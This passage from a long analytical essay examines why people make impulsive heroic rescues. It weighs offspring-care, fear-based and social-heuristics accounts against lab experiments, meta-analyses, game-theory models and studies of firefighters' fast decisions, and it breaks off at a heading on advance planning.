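Piliavin's list of circumstances doesn't explain why people would have an impulse to rescue. Stephanie Preston, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, proposes that the impulse comes from the care of offspring. A mother rat that finds a pup outside the nest carries it back, and Preston thinks a similar system can lead a person to enter a burning building or icy water to save a stranger.

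*Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes how the system works in rats, mice and monkeys. The system includes the amygdala, which helps to detect emotionally important things, the orbitofrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens, which are involved in value and motivation, and the regions that control movement. A part of the hypothalamus called the medial preoptic area is critical for retrieving the young. Animals tend to avoid newborns before they have young of their own. They begin to approach them after giving birth, but virgin females and even males also do so once they get used to the young. Animals that have made this change will also retrieve and protect the distressed young of others. Preston's argument depends on this last finding, because it means a helpless creature in distress can set off a rescue even if it isn't the rescuer's own child.

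In a person, the sequence would begin with the sight or sound of someone helpless who needs immediate aid. This produces an urge to approach, which competes with an urge to keep away. If the urge to approach wins, the body prepares to move and the person goes, perhaps before they could give a reason. Washington's rescue has almost every element of this sequence, including the baby. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, a 2023 study co-authored by Preston, describes its support for the idea as preliminary. It suggests that people may feel physically drawn towards victims who are vulnerable, distressed and in need of "immediate aid that we can provide".

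On Preston's account, the helper's competence is part of the mechanism. People feel a strong urge to help when they already know a suitable action and expect it to work, although they need not think this through. A strong swimmer who sees a child go under would therefore feel a stronger urge to help than a non-swimmer would. Training would give people more actions they could use. The urge is less blind than the phrase "parental instinct" suggests, since it varies with the helper's chance of success.

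The urge can also fail to produce any movement. In *When Threat Is Near, Get Out of Here*, people who could do nothing about an approaching threat became more frozen and attentive, and their hearts slowed, whereas people who could avoid it turned their attention to preparing a response. A bystander who does not know what to do may respond like the people who could do nothing. The number of bystanders also seems to matter, since when people in a brain scanner watch an elderly woman collapse, the areas that control movement and register touch are less active the more bystanders there are in the scene. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* proposes that signs of need trigger an automatic urge to help only in someone who already feels concern for the victim.

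The animal evidence is stronger for pups than for adults. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, studied the brains of mice that rescued pups in the face of adversity. They also note a dispute over whether rodents that free trapped adults or revive unresponsive ones are helping, ending their own alarm or preparing for a possible threat. A review by Chen, Han and Yin (2023), *Why help others?*, found three motives across rodents, other primates and young children: concern for the other, relief of one's own distress, and a wish for company, any of which could lead a rat to open a cage-mate's trap.

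The evidence from humans has a similar gap. According to *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior*, the hormone oxytocin, given as a nasal spray, changes how the amygdala responds to infants and makes women more responsive to crying. These findings link human parental care to the chemistry of other mammals. Preston's proposal adds that the same system acts when a construction worker sees a grown man on a subway track, but nobody has observed this.

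### Helping under threat of electric shock

Preston argues that people are most likely to help when they are not under threat themselves. But a helper's own fear might also contribute to helping, since rats given drugs that reduce anxiety help other rats less, and mice bred for low anxiety make poor mothers. Vieira and Olsson (2022) tested this idea in *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans* by offering people the chance to protect someone from electric shocks at the risk of being shocked too.

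Each of the 49 participants met a man who posed as another volunteer but was working with the researchers, then lay in a brain scanner watching what appeared to be live video of him. A circle on the screen was green if he faced no shock, yellow for one and red for two. It stood still on the left for four seconds, then moved right for four seconds, and any shock came when it reached the end. Participants sometimes had to decide while the circle was still on the left, when the threat was distant, and sometimes just before the shock. They had between 1.25 and 1.75 seconds to decide in both cases, so a near threat did not leave them less time. If they pressed "do not help", the other man always got the shock and they got none. If they pressed "help", there was about a 70 per cent chance that both of them would get it.

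On a one-shock trial, helping reduces the other man's expected shocks from 1 to 0.7 but raises the helper's from 0 to 0.7, so the expected total rises from 1 to 1.4. Someone who cared equally about both people's pain would never help. Yet people in an earlier experiment with a similar task chose to help so often that the responses were heavily skewed. Pilot tests for the scanner study showed the same pattern. The researchers needed some refusals so they could analyse the brain activity during them, so they falsely told participants that they could help only a set number of times and should try to balance their choices.

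The earlier experiment, with 98 participants, had found that people were more likely to help when the shock was near than when it was distant, and that they responded faster and their hearts beat faster. In the scanner study, however, helping did not differ reliably between near and distant threats (p = 0.22), or between one shock and two (p = 0.21). Twenty-seven people helped more when the threat was near, 11 helped more when it was distant and 11 showed no difference, but the researchers ran no test on those counts. Decisions about near threats were again faster, by about 170 milliseconds. Vieira and Olsson suggest that the instruction to balance choices, or the smaller sample, could have hidden the effect on helping. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about concern for others helped somewhat less often, the reverse of what most theories of altruism predict, but the sample was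 too small to support a firm conclusion.

Using brain scans, the researchers found more activity before decisions to help in the insula, the dorsal anterior cingulate and the periaqueductal gray, areas that coordinate fast escape when a person is in danger. Before refusals, they found more in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, which are more involved when danger is distant and there is time to assess it. In a separate analysis, people whose left amygdala and left insula tracked the threat to themselves more closely helped more often. The researchers found no such link for any region's tracking of the other man's distress. They concluded that people need not override their defensive responses to help, and that these responses may even enable them to help.

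The results support that conclusion less clearly than the abstract implies. The difference between helping and refusing appeared only when the threat was distant, although the escape areas ought to matter most when it is near. The insula and cingulate were also more active for distant threats than for near ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants refused so rarely that the main comparison combined refusals with the green trials, in which nobody was in danger. When the researchers separated the two, only 28 participants had enough refusals to be included. The insula still showed the effect, but only on two-shock trials, and the periaqueductal gray and cingulate no longer showed it.

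In the published peer reviews, one reviewer wrote that the instruction to balance choices would "undermine most of the study conclusions". Vieira and Olsson replied that participants still chose freely on every trial, so the activity before each choice was still informative. The same reviewer doubted that the analysis could separate fear for oneself from a response to the other man's distress, since participants always faced both at once. Vieira and Olsson answered that they wanted to know which of the two was associated with helping, whether or not they involved different parts of the brain.

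A simpler explanation for the insula result is that participants who had already decided to help were expecting pain. Pressing "help" raised a participant's own risk of a shock from zero to 70 per cent, and the insula is active when people expect pain. The fear would then be a result of deciding to help. The scans cannot show which came first, because participants may have decided before they pressed the button.

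### Strangers, unskilled helpers and slow danger

The three accounts overlap, since each expects fast help for a visible victim in sudden trouble. They come apart over less typical emergencies.

| | Impulsive helping | Offspring care | Helper's own fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The victim is a stranger** | Less likely to get impulsive help than someone the bystander has met | Gets help if helpless and distressed | Gets help if the danger is close enough to frighten the helper |
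| **The helper lacks the skill** | Helps anyway, since nobody is weighing costs | Feels a weak urge or none | Tends to freeze if no action seems possible |
| **The danger grows slowly** | Weighs the costs as usual | Feels sympathy but little urge to move | Has time to assess the risk, and helps less |

The first account has trouble explaining why people help strangers. Nearly everyone in the subway experiment helped a man with a cane whom they had never met, and William Pennel went back twice to a burning car full of strangers. Prior acquaintance may make help more likely, but it is not required. Preston's account explains these cases better than the first account does, but it explains the racial difference in *Racing to help* less well, because a Black victim is no less helpless than a White one in the same emergency. Aversion might have blocked the urge to help, but then the account needs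 to specify in advance what blocks it.

The accounts differ most over unskilled helpers. Some rescuers in the Chinese drowning reports went into the water although they could not swim, which looks like the purest and most dangerous form of impulsive helping. This counts against Preston's emphasis on competence, unless the rescuers believed at the time that they could manage, as people wading into shallow-looking water often do. As with the medallists, the reports leave out anyone who felt no urge to go in and stayed on the bank.

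Slow danger suppresses help in some experiments. In Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room, described in a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups of three, even after it had filled the room. The participants appeared to be in danger themselves, so fear for oneself did not reliably produce action when the danger was gradual and ambiguous. By contrast, *Acute anxiety during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed four separate samples of 150 Americans, a week apart, as cases climbed in the spring, and found that people who felt more threatened reported more everyday acts of altruism. This agrees with the idea that fear promotes helping, but the study relies on people's own reports of acts such as giving time or money, and generous people may also worry more.

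People sometimes make heroic rescues even when the danger develops slowly. Washington had time to speak to a dispatcher before she moved, and some of the helpers in the British terror attacks considered withdrawing. Impulse does little to explain why they went forward.

### How far an electric shock can stand in for mortal danger

Whether greater danger brings more help depends on whether the victim or the helper faces it. Studies of surveillance footage, which Vieira and Olsson cite, have found that bystanders are more likely to intervene in more dangerous incidents, probably in part because the danger shows how badly the victim needs help. *Are you more risk-seeking when helping others?* separated urgency from risk to the helper by asking 88 people whether they would help strangers in dilemmas that varied in both. When the risk was low, urgency raised the share of choices to help from 0.66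 to 0.81. When the risk was high, urgency lowered it, and the reported averages imply a fall from about 0.70 to about 0.41. The situations were imagined, so these choices may not predict what people do in a real emergency, but of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what happens when the risk to the helper is serious.

Unlike imagined dilemmas, the shock experiments involved real pain. Vieira and Olsson call the shocks aversive, but participants had consented to them, could expect to recover from each one within moments, and had reason to trust that the researchers would not allow any injury. Each person also chose 96 times whether to risk a shock, so anyone who regretted helping could refuse on the next trial, whereas a rescuer who drowns has no later chance to choose differently.

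Doubling the number of shocks made no measurable difference to helping, which gives no support for extending the results to a danger thousands of times worse. Fear might keep promoting help as it grows, or only until people freeze or run. The two shock levels are too close together to distinguish these possibilities.

The setting was also a poor one for producing impulsive help. Piliavin found that people help impulsively when they are on their feet and do not suspect an experiment, but Vieira and Olsson's participants lay in a scanner, knew they were in a study, and had been told to ration their help. Such an experiment can show that some fear is compatible with helping, and perhaps that people who feel the threat keenly help more. It is much weaker evidence about the moment Autrey jumped from the platform, because no participant had to risk everything at once.

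## How everyday cooperation could become a default in emergencies

Caring for offspring and responding to fear are abilities that people share with other mammals. Rand looks for the impulse to help in something more ordinary, the favours that people do for one another every day. His social heuristics hypothesis holds that behaviour which pays in everyday life becomes an intuitive default, and that people then apply it in unusual situations where it may not pay at all. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb.)

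Helping usually benefits the helper because people meet again. A worker who covers a colleague's shift can expect the favour back, and one who always refuses gets a bad reputation. After years of this, people may help without working out what they will get in return. They help a stranger they will never see again in the same way, unless they stop to think and notice that this time they have nothing to gain. Rand and Epstein treat rescue as the extreme case, in which someone applies a default formed among friends, relatives and co-workers to a situation where helping could be fatal.

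One medallist's statement fits this explanation unusually well. Kermit Kubitz, who was 60, saw a man in a bakery stab a 15-year-old girl. He went for the attacker, who stabbed him too. Kubitz put it down to instinct, but the reason he gave was reciprocal: "if it were my daughter, you'd do it for me". He also compared it to his feeling that he would do something if anyone in his platoon came under attack. That rule benefits soldiers who protect one another every day, and he seems to have applied it in the bakery.

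Kubitz may have come up with these reasons afterwards. Rand and Epstein did not test where the medallists' impulses came from, and they rely on laboratory games for that part of the argument. In some of those experiments, playing a long or short series of repeated games changed how people then treated an anonymous stranger in a single game, so a default can carry over, at least within a laboratory session.

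### When stopping to think is worth the price

The hypothesis raises a puzzle, because if helping a stranger brings no return, people who always check before helping should do better than people who don't. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, addressed this with a mathematical model in which checking lowers a person's payoff. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restated and extended the model.

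The model's agents meet in pairs. Each can cooperate, which means paying a cost *c* to give the partner a larger benefit *b*, or do nothing, which game theorists call defecting. A share *p* of these encounters are repeated, so that what an agent does now has consequences later, and the remaining 1 − *p* are one-off. (In the first section, *p* was a rescuer's risk of death. Here it is only the share of repeated encounters.)

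In a one-off encounter, a player always does better by defecting, which saves *c* whatever the partner does. In a repeated encounter, two cooperators each gain *b* − *c*, but if either defects, both get nothing. A player whose partner cooperates therefore does better by cooperating too.

An agent doesn't know at the outset which kind of encounter it is in. It can act on intuition, which produces the same response in both kinds, or deliberate to find out. Deliberation takes time and attention away from other things. The amount it takes varies at random from one encounter to the next, and each agent deliberates only when that amount is no higher than its threshold, *T*.

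Suppose an agent's intuition is to cooperate. Deliberating is useful to it only if it changes what the agent does. In a repeated encounter it changes nothing, since the agent would have cooperated anyway. In a one-off encounter the agent switches to defecting and saves *c*. Before the agent knows which kind it faces, the expected gain from deliberating is

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *c* = *c*(1 − *p*).

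The best value of *T* is *c*(1 − *p*), because paying more than that to deliberate loses money on average. The table shows the results for *c* = 1 and a price that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Share of repeated encounters (*p*) | Highest price worth paying, *c*(1 − *p*) | Encounters in which the agent deliberates | One-off encounters in which it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
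| 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the agent helps nine out of ten of the partners who can never repay it, though it would have done better to defect each time. But before it checks, it has only a one-in-ten chance of being in a one-off encounter, where defecting would save it 1. Giving up more than 0.1 to check would therefore lower its average payoff.

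Cooperating is the better default only when enough encounters are repeated. An agent that cooperates without checking loses *c* in each one-off encounter, and an agent that defects without checking gives up *b* − *c* in each repeated one. If a share *p* of encounters are repeated, cooperating has the smaller expected loss when *p*(*b* − *c*) > *c*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*b*. If *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, more than a quarter of encounters must be repeated.

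Above that level, a population of intuitive cooperators is stable, meaning that no single agent gains by switching strategy. But a population that always defects is also stable, whatever the value of *p*, because a lone cooperator has nobody to cooperate with. To determine which strategy natural selection would favour, Bear and colleagues compare their payoffs when half the population uses each. The cooperators earn more if *p*(*b* − *c*) − 2*T* + *T*² is positive. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and therefore *T* = 1 − *p*, this condition becomes *p*² + 3*p* > 1, which holds when *p* is above about 0.30.

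### From everyday favours to a burning car

Applying the model directly to a rescue gives the opposite of the result Rand and Epstein need. The highest deliberation cost an agent should accept, *c*(1 − *p*), is proportional to the cost of helping, *c*. If *p* = 0.9 and helping costs 1,000 instead of 1, an agent should accept a deliberation cost of up to 100, far higher than any in the model. Agents who regularly faced such costs of helping would always deliberate.

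Their explanation therefore works only if people carry over into emergencies both a readiness to help and an everyday sense of how much thought a request for help deserves. That sense suits lending someone a ladder but not entering a burning car. People could make this mistake, especially if they have never faced mortal danger before, but that is an added assumption that is not part of the model.

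Deliberating can also do more harm in an emergency, where ten seconds of thought may end the victim's chance of survival, and this would favour acting at once. But that harm falls mainly on the victim, whereas in the model the agent who deliberates bears the loss. A rescuer who hurries to prevent harm to the victim already cares about the victim, so a default learned from exchanging favours isn't needed to explain why they help.

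A burning car looks nothing like a colleague asking for a favour, so it isn't obvious why the same default should apply. Bear and colleagues address a version of this objection by letting intuition respond to cues. Selection can still favour an intuition that ignores the cues and cooperates everywhere, if repeated encounters are common enough. Suppose a cue correctly tells one-off encounters from repeated ones three times in four. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, and a partner who cooperates in repeated encounters, cooperating despite a "one-off" cue is the better choice whenever *p*, the probability that an encounter is repeated, is above 0.5. If the cue is right 99 times in 100, *p* must be above 0.97. An emergency is a strong cue that the situation is unusual. It also signals a high cost, which the model's agents can't detect because cooperating costs the same in every encounter.

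Bear and colleagues also consider deliberation that makes mistakes. An agent that wrongly concludes that an encounter is one-off loses the whole benefit of the relationship. If deliberation is right nine times in ten and *p* = 0.6, the most payoff worth giving up to deliberate drops from 0.40 to about 0.18, and once *p* is above 0.75, deliberating isn't worth giving up any. A larger benefit to the recipient, *b*, makes deliberating even less worthwhile, but only because a cooperating partner returns that benefit. Most people who pull a stranger out of a river get nothing comparable back, so this result seems to be weak support for the idea that a rescuer should hesitate less when the victim has more to gain.

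How often people deliberate may also depend on where they live. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, modelled agents who interact only with their neighbours in a network. When each agent had few neighbours, cooperators clustered together, intuitive cooperation succeeded at lower values of *p*, and agents deliberated less. Bear and Rand conclude in an Evonomics article that institutions that reward cooperation will build a cooperative default that spills over into other settings. If the same default drives rescues, people who live where everyday cooperation is rewarded should attempt more of them. Testing this would require counting the emergencies in which nobody stepped in, as well as the rescues.

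The claim that thinking can only undermine cooperation assumes that every level of effort needed to deliberate, within a given range, is equally likely. Jagau and van Veelen relaxed this assumption in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017). If intermediate levels are the most common, as in a bell curve, selection can also favour agents who defect on impulse and cooperate only after thinking. The theory therefore allows for both people who cooperate on impulse and people who cooperate only after thinking, and only evidence can show which kind is common.

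Myrseth and Wollbrant raise a more basic objection in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*. They argue that the 2016 model roots all cooperation in self-interest, because an agent that cooperated in one-off encounters even after deliberating would earn less than the others and die out. Bear and Rand replied that their model is consistent with altruism and helps to explain how it evolved. They have a point about motives, because the payoffs determine which strategies spread, not what anyone feels. A woman whose default is to help may feel only concern for the person in front of her.

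The objection still matters for rescue, because the model cannot explain a person who thinks about a one-off danger, sees that they have nothing to gain, and goes ahead anyway. Some of the people who cared for the injured in the British terror attacks seem to have done this. At best, the model explains only the medallists who acted without stopping to think.

### Making people decide quickly

Rand, Greene and Nowak tested the hypothesis in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), the study that began the dispute over intuition and cooperation. They put people into anonymous groups of four and gave each person a small sum, 40 cents in the online version. Each person chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among the four. Contributors got back only half of each cent they put in, so each person earned the most by keeping the money, but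 the group earned the most if everyone gave everything.

The researchers told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds. Those who had to hurry gave more. In another experiment, people first wrote about a time when intuition or careful reasoning had served them well or badly, and those whose writing favoured intuition also gave more. Rand and Epstein later took their control statements from this writing task.

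Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014) found no effect. In 2017 Bouwmeester and colleagues reported the combined results of 21 laboratories that had repeated one of the time-pressure experiments, following a plan fixed in advance. In the original data, participants told to hurry had given 8.6 percentage points more of their money than those told to wait. Across the 21 laboratories, those told to hurry gave 0.37 points less.

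About 66 per cent of the participants in the hurried condition missed the ten-second limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues counted only people who followed their instructions, the hurried group gave 10.4 points more, compared with 15.3 in the original experiment. Much of the later argument is about whether it is right to exclude the people who took too long.

Excluding people who miss the time limit can create an effect where none exists. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70 per cent, the other half decide slowly and give 50 per cent, and hurrying changes nobody's gift. After the exclusions, the hurried group contains only quick deciders and averages 70 per cent. Nearly everyone can wait ten seconds, so the group told to wait keeps both kinds of people and averages 60 per cent, leaving a ten-point gap that time pressure did not cause.

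Rand has argued that dropping the slow participants is justified because people who met the time limit did not differ from the others in the characteristics researchers recorded. Kvarven and colleagues (2020) reanalysed data from one of his papers and found that they did differ. Even if they hadn't, the groups could have differed in unrecorded ways, such as how confusing they found the game.

Rand is right that a time limit is a weak test when most people miss it, because counting everyone in the hurried group dilutes any real effect. But if hurrying had raised giving by ten points among the third who met the deadline and had not affected anyone else, the whole group's average would still have risen by more than three points. The 21 laboratories found no increase at all.

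Mosleh and Rand point to a later preregistered study that solved the problem of missed deadlines and still found more cooperation under time pressure than after a delay. This appears to be the 2017 study by Everett and colleagues, one of three preregistered projects that Kvarven and colleagues combined. The combined effect was 0.79 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The Everett study is evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't outweigh the larger replication.

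### What the meta-analyses found

Besides using time pressure, researchers have made people rely on intuition by giving them a second mental task while they decide, tiring them out beforehand, or asking them to trust their feelings. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. In games where cooperating could not increase a player's own earnings, promoting intuition raised cooperation by about six percentage points. According to Bear and colleagues, it made no difference in games where cooperating could increase those earnings, as the hypothesis predicts, because careful thought and the default lead to the same choice in those games.

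Kvarven and colleagues' larger meta-analysis covered 82 experiments with one-shot games and included participants who had not followed the instructions. Intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points on average (p = 0.005), but the effect varied widely between experiments. Much of it came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, which had an average effect of about 15 points. The average effect in the time-pressure experiments was 0.6 points. Without the six emotion experiments, the overall effect was about 1 point and not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

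Kvarven and colleagues suggest that participants hear an instruction to follow their heart as a request to be nice, and an instruction to use their head as a warning not to be gullible. If so, the six experiments show how people respond to a hint, not what they do without thinking. Another possibility is that emotion drives cooperation and that the other methods fail to engage it. That would be relevant to rescue, where feelings run high, but the hypothesis as Rand stated it gave no reason to expect that only instructions like these would work.

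Rand replied to an early version of this analysis in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019), which reports his own meta-analysis of 91 experiments. He blamed the null result on Kvarven and colleagues' decision to leave out games in which players move in turn. He attributed many of the failures in the literature to poorly designed studies, in which many participants had ignored the instructions or misunderstood the game. Kvarven and colleagues then added the games they had left out, and the result hardly changed. They also found that effects were not significantly larger in studies where more people followed the instructions.

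A true effect of one percentage point is possible, but Kvarven and colleagues calculated that a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Most experiments on intuitive cooperation have been far smaller, so those that reported a significant increase probably overestimated the effect.

### Whether intuition favours the self

Even if intuition does little for cooperation, it may push people in other directions. Capraro (2024), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, brought together experiments on cooperation, altruism, truth telling, reciprocity and moral rules. He concludes that intuition favours heuristics related to the instinct for self-preservation. People who rely on intuition avoid being harmed and dislike ending up with less than others. They also avoid harming others, especially when doing so could harm themselves.

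This is a bigger problem for Rand and Epstein than a null result. Someone who avoids harm by intuition should approach a burning car only after reflection. Medallists' accounts of acting without thinking could still be accurate, because people whose intuition held them back did not win medals. But the medallists' impulse would then be an exception to the human default, and everyday cooperation would not explain it.

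Capraro's conclusion covers a wide range of social decisions but not rescue, so the conflict may be less direct than it looks. Avoiding a small loss of money differs from avoiding death, and a strong response to a screaming victim might override a default that holds when nobody is in distress.

A cooperative default might fail when people are under the most pressure. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), Capraro and Cococcioni found that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion both favoured selfish choices. They speculate that cooperation first rises and then falls as people lose the ability to deliberate. On their account, a person needs some thought to recognise that a new situation resembles a familiar one, and without time for that, the cooperative default never comes into play. Emergencies are both unfamiliar and hurried, so on this view an everyday default should be least reliable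 in them. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021) found that people also cooperated less when they had a second task to perform.

The default may also depend on what others expect of a person. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 22 experiments, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues studied the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. They argued that society expects women to be altruistic and punishes them when they are not, so relying on intuition should increase giving by women but not men, and their results fit this prediction. Two years later, a meta-analysis by Fromell and colleagues found that relying on intuition had no effect on women's giving and reduced men's. Most of the medallists in Rand and Epstein's sample were men. The hypothesis could accommodate this by adding that society expects men to be physically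 brave, but an explanation that fits either result needs independent evidence about those expectations.

### What games for small sums can show about risking death

Rand and Epstein cite evidence that how people play economic games predicts whether they help in a task that doesn't look like part of an experiment. Researchers can also assign some players to hurry and others to wait, which makes games the best available test of the general claim that thinking makes people less helpful. These experiments have mostly found effects near zero.

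The games are much weaker evidence of how people act when the danger is great. A player in the 2012 game could lose at most 40 cents, to people who were not in any trouble. The experimenters made up the deadline, and it gave players no information. When someone is drowning in a river, the lack of time is itself a reason to go in, because nobody else may arrive soon enough. A person may act quickly for that reason without being generally more generous when rushed.

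The average effect would also be tiny if intuition made one person in a hundred much more willing to help and left everyone else unchanged, and the medallists could come mainly from that one per cent. Kvarven and colleagues found little variation between experiments once they removed the six emotional ones, but experiments with similar mixtures of people would all give similar averages. Strømland and Torsvik looked for variation between individuals in the dictator game and found little. But ordinary volunteers probably include few potential Carnegie medallists, so such a search could easily miss them.

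Greater danger might frighten people into deliberating, as the model's threshold implies, or it might come with a need so urgent that they stop weighing the risk. Evidence from 40-cent decisions cannot show which would happen, and scaling up a one-point effect to match the danger would be guesswork.

### Why it can pay not to calculate

In Bear and Rand's model, helping without thinking in a one-off encounter is a mistake that an agent accepts because checking takes effort. People can also be rewarded for not calculating if others can see it. Jagau and van Veelen extended the model to allow for this, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*. When players can observe whether a partner deliberates, choosing not to deliberate can be a strategy.

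Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak had already analysed the idea in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In each round of their game, one player receives a sealed envelope containing the amount she would gain by letting her partner down. She may look inside before deciding whether to cooperate, and her partner sees whether she looked. The partner then decides whether to continue the relationship.

Let *a* be what she gains from each round in which she cooperates, and *w* the chance that a further round follows. A relationship that lasts is worth *a* + *wa* + *w*²*a* + … = *a*/(1 − *w*) to her. Let the temptation be small (*L*) in most rounds and large (*H*) in a fraction *h* of them. If the partner leaves as soon as she looks or defects, she does best to cooperate without looking when

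*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ (1 − *h*)*L* + *hH*.

The relationship only needs to be worth more than the average temptation, not more than the largest one. Suppose *a* = 1, *w* = 0.9, *L* = 2, *H* = 30 and *h* = 0.2. The relationship is then worth 10 and the average temptation is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6, so the condition holds. But if she opened an envelope and found 30, she would defect, because 30 is more than 10.

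Her partner also has a reason to distrust anyone who looks. Suppose he gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 10 when she doesn't. A player who looks will let him down in one round out of five, so he expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 per round and would rather leave. A friend who never checks how demanding a favour will be is worth keeping because she will help even on the rare occasion when it is very demanding.

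The game explains better than Bear and Rand's model why a person might disregard even an enormous risk to himself. A spouse or fellow soldier may value someone because he wouldn't stop to work out the odds. The same disposition could then lead him to jump into a river to save a stranger, with whom he has no relationship to protect.

But the condition also limits how common large temptations can be. If the relationship is worth 10 and staying alive, the large temptation, is worth 10,000, then *h* must be below about 1 in 1,250. Never looking is therefore worthwhile only for people who rarely face mortal danger, which includes most civilians. Soldiers in heavy combat would need much more valuable relationships, or some other reason not to look. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the value a person may place on a comrade's life for its own sake.

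*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand, 2016) tested whether people use uncalculating help to signal that they can be trusted. Participants decided whether to pay to help someone else. In one experiment they could first check how much helping would cost, and in another the researchers measured how long they took to decide. A second participant then decided how much money to entrust to them. Some of the first participants knew that the second would learn whether they had checked the cost or how long they had taken, and others knew that only their decision would be visible.

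People were more likely to help without checking, or to help quickly, when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted these helpers more, and the trust was justified, since the helpers returned more of the money. A disposition to help without calculating can therefore bring rewards, as the envelope game requires. But the fact that people calculated less when observed is hard to reconcile with the idea that all uncalculating help is an automatic default.

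How quickly someone decides also affects how people judge their character outside games. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), described two men who each find a wallet full of cash. One quickly decides what to do, and the other decides only after long thought. People think better of the quick one when both men hand in the wallet and worse of him when both keep it, apparently because a quick choice suggests that he had no doubts.

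Observers can misread a quick decision. Evans and Rand (2018) found in a review that people use decision time to predict who will cooperate, but that the time people take when choosing at their own pace mainly reflects how torn they are, not whether they deliberate. A rescuer who goes at once may have considered the danger and felt no conflict about it. Onlookers will admire him for not thinking, and he has little reason to correct them if he wants their trust or accepts their description.

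## How training and prior resolve turn a considered choice into a fast act

A rescuer who didn't stop to think may have done the thinking earlier. In the spring of 2004, Jason Dunham, a 22-year-old corporal in the US Marines, argued with two comrades at an outpost in Iraq about how to survive a grenade. Some weeks later, an insurgent dropped a live grenade next to him, and Dunham covered it with his helmet. If the conversation prepared him, his decision may have drawn on that earlier thinking even if he didn't think in the moment.

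Earlier thought or practice can speed up an act. People may recognise a kind of situation they have met many times, have planned what to do when a particular thing happens, or be so committed to a group that they don't need to deliberate before saving its members.

### Recognising a familiar situation

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers who direct crews and equipment at fires and had 23 years' experience on average. Each officer told the whole story of a difficult incident, then went back through it with the interviewers along a timeline. The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, moments when at least two courses of action were open.

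The officers hardly felt that they had made any choices, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard ones. The officers often could not name an alternative to what they had done, and the interviewers had to suggest one. The table shows how they settled on an action, both including and excluding an oil pumping station fire that burned for almost a week.

| How the officer settled on an action | All 156 decision points | Without the pumping station (134) |
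|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and did what usually works | 127 (81%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared two or more options | 18 (12%) | 10 (7%) |
| Worked out a new course of action | 11 (7%) | 7 (5%) |

The local officers had never seen anything like the pumping-station fire, and they made many of their decisions about it in consultation over several hours. They compared options more often when they lacked relevant experience and had time to talk. Across all the incidents, the officers made 78 per cent of their decisions in under a minute.

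Klein and colleagues called the usual process a recognition-primed decision. The officer sees cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof, and matches them to a pattern built up over hundreds of fires. The pattern supplies a goal, an expectation of what should happen next and a typical action. If he has doubts, he imagines carrying out that action, then goes ahead, alters it or moves on to the next option. He never compares the options side by side. Klein (2008) later described experience as a repertoire of such patterns.

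One of the officers had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped off a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a sign. He considered the standard harness, but it fastens at the front, and he pictured his crew endangering her and themselves by turning her over. A second device had the same fault. He tried to think of another way to use it, gave up, and then remembered the belts firefighters wear on ladders, which buckle from behind. He thought all this through in less than a minute. The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists.

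His decision was fast, and it depended on the outcome, because he rejected each method for what it would have done to her. The study doesn't show that the other decisions depended on outcomes in this way. In most of the 127 cases the officer acted without examining the option at all, and Klein and colleagues admit that they had difficulty telling a pattern match from a rule of the form "if x, then do y". The few cases in which events did not go as the officer expected are better evidence. One lieutenant was directing water at what seemed to be the seat of a house fire, but the water did too little, and the room was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He put it down to a sixth sense, but he had evidently been checking results against expectations.

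The interviews share some weaknesses with the medallists' accounts, because the officers relied on memory and four of the events had happened more than five years earlier. The researchers also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. However, they chose difficult incidents and asked about deliberation first, and both choices should have helped reveal any comparing of options the officers had done.

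A fire officer's experience teaches him how to carry out a rescue. His job largely determines whether he should attempt one, and he often sends other people into the danger. Recognition therefore explains the skilled part of a rescue better than the commitment to it. Frank LaFerrara's old lifeguard course can explain how he brought the girl in through the waves, but a man with the same training could have stayed on the beach.

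### Planning a response in advance

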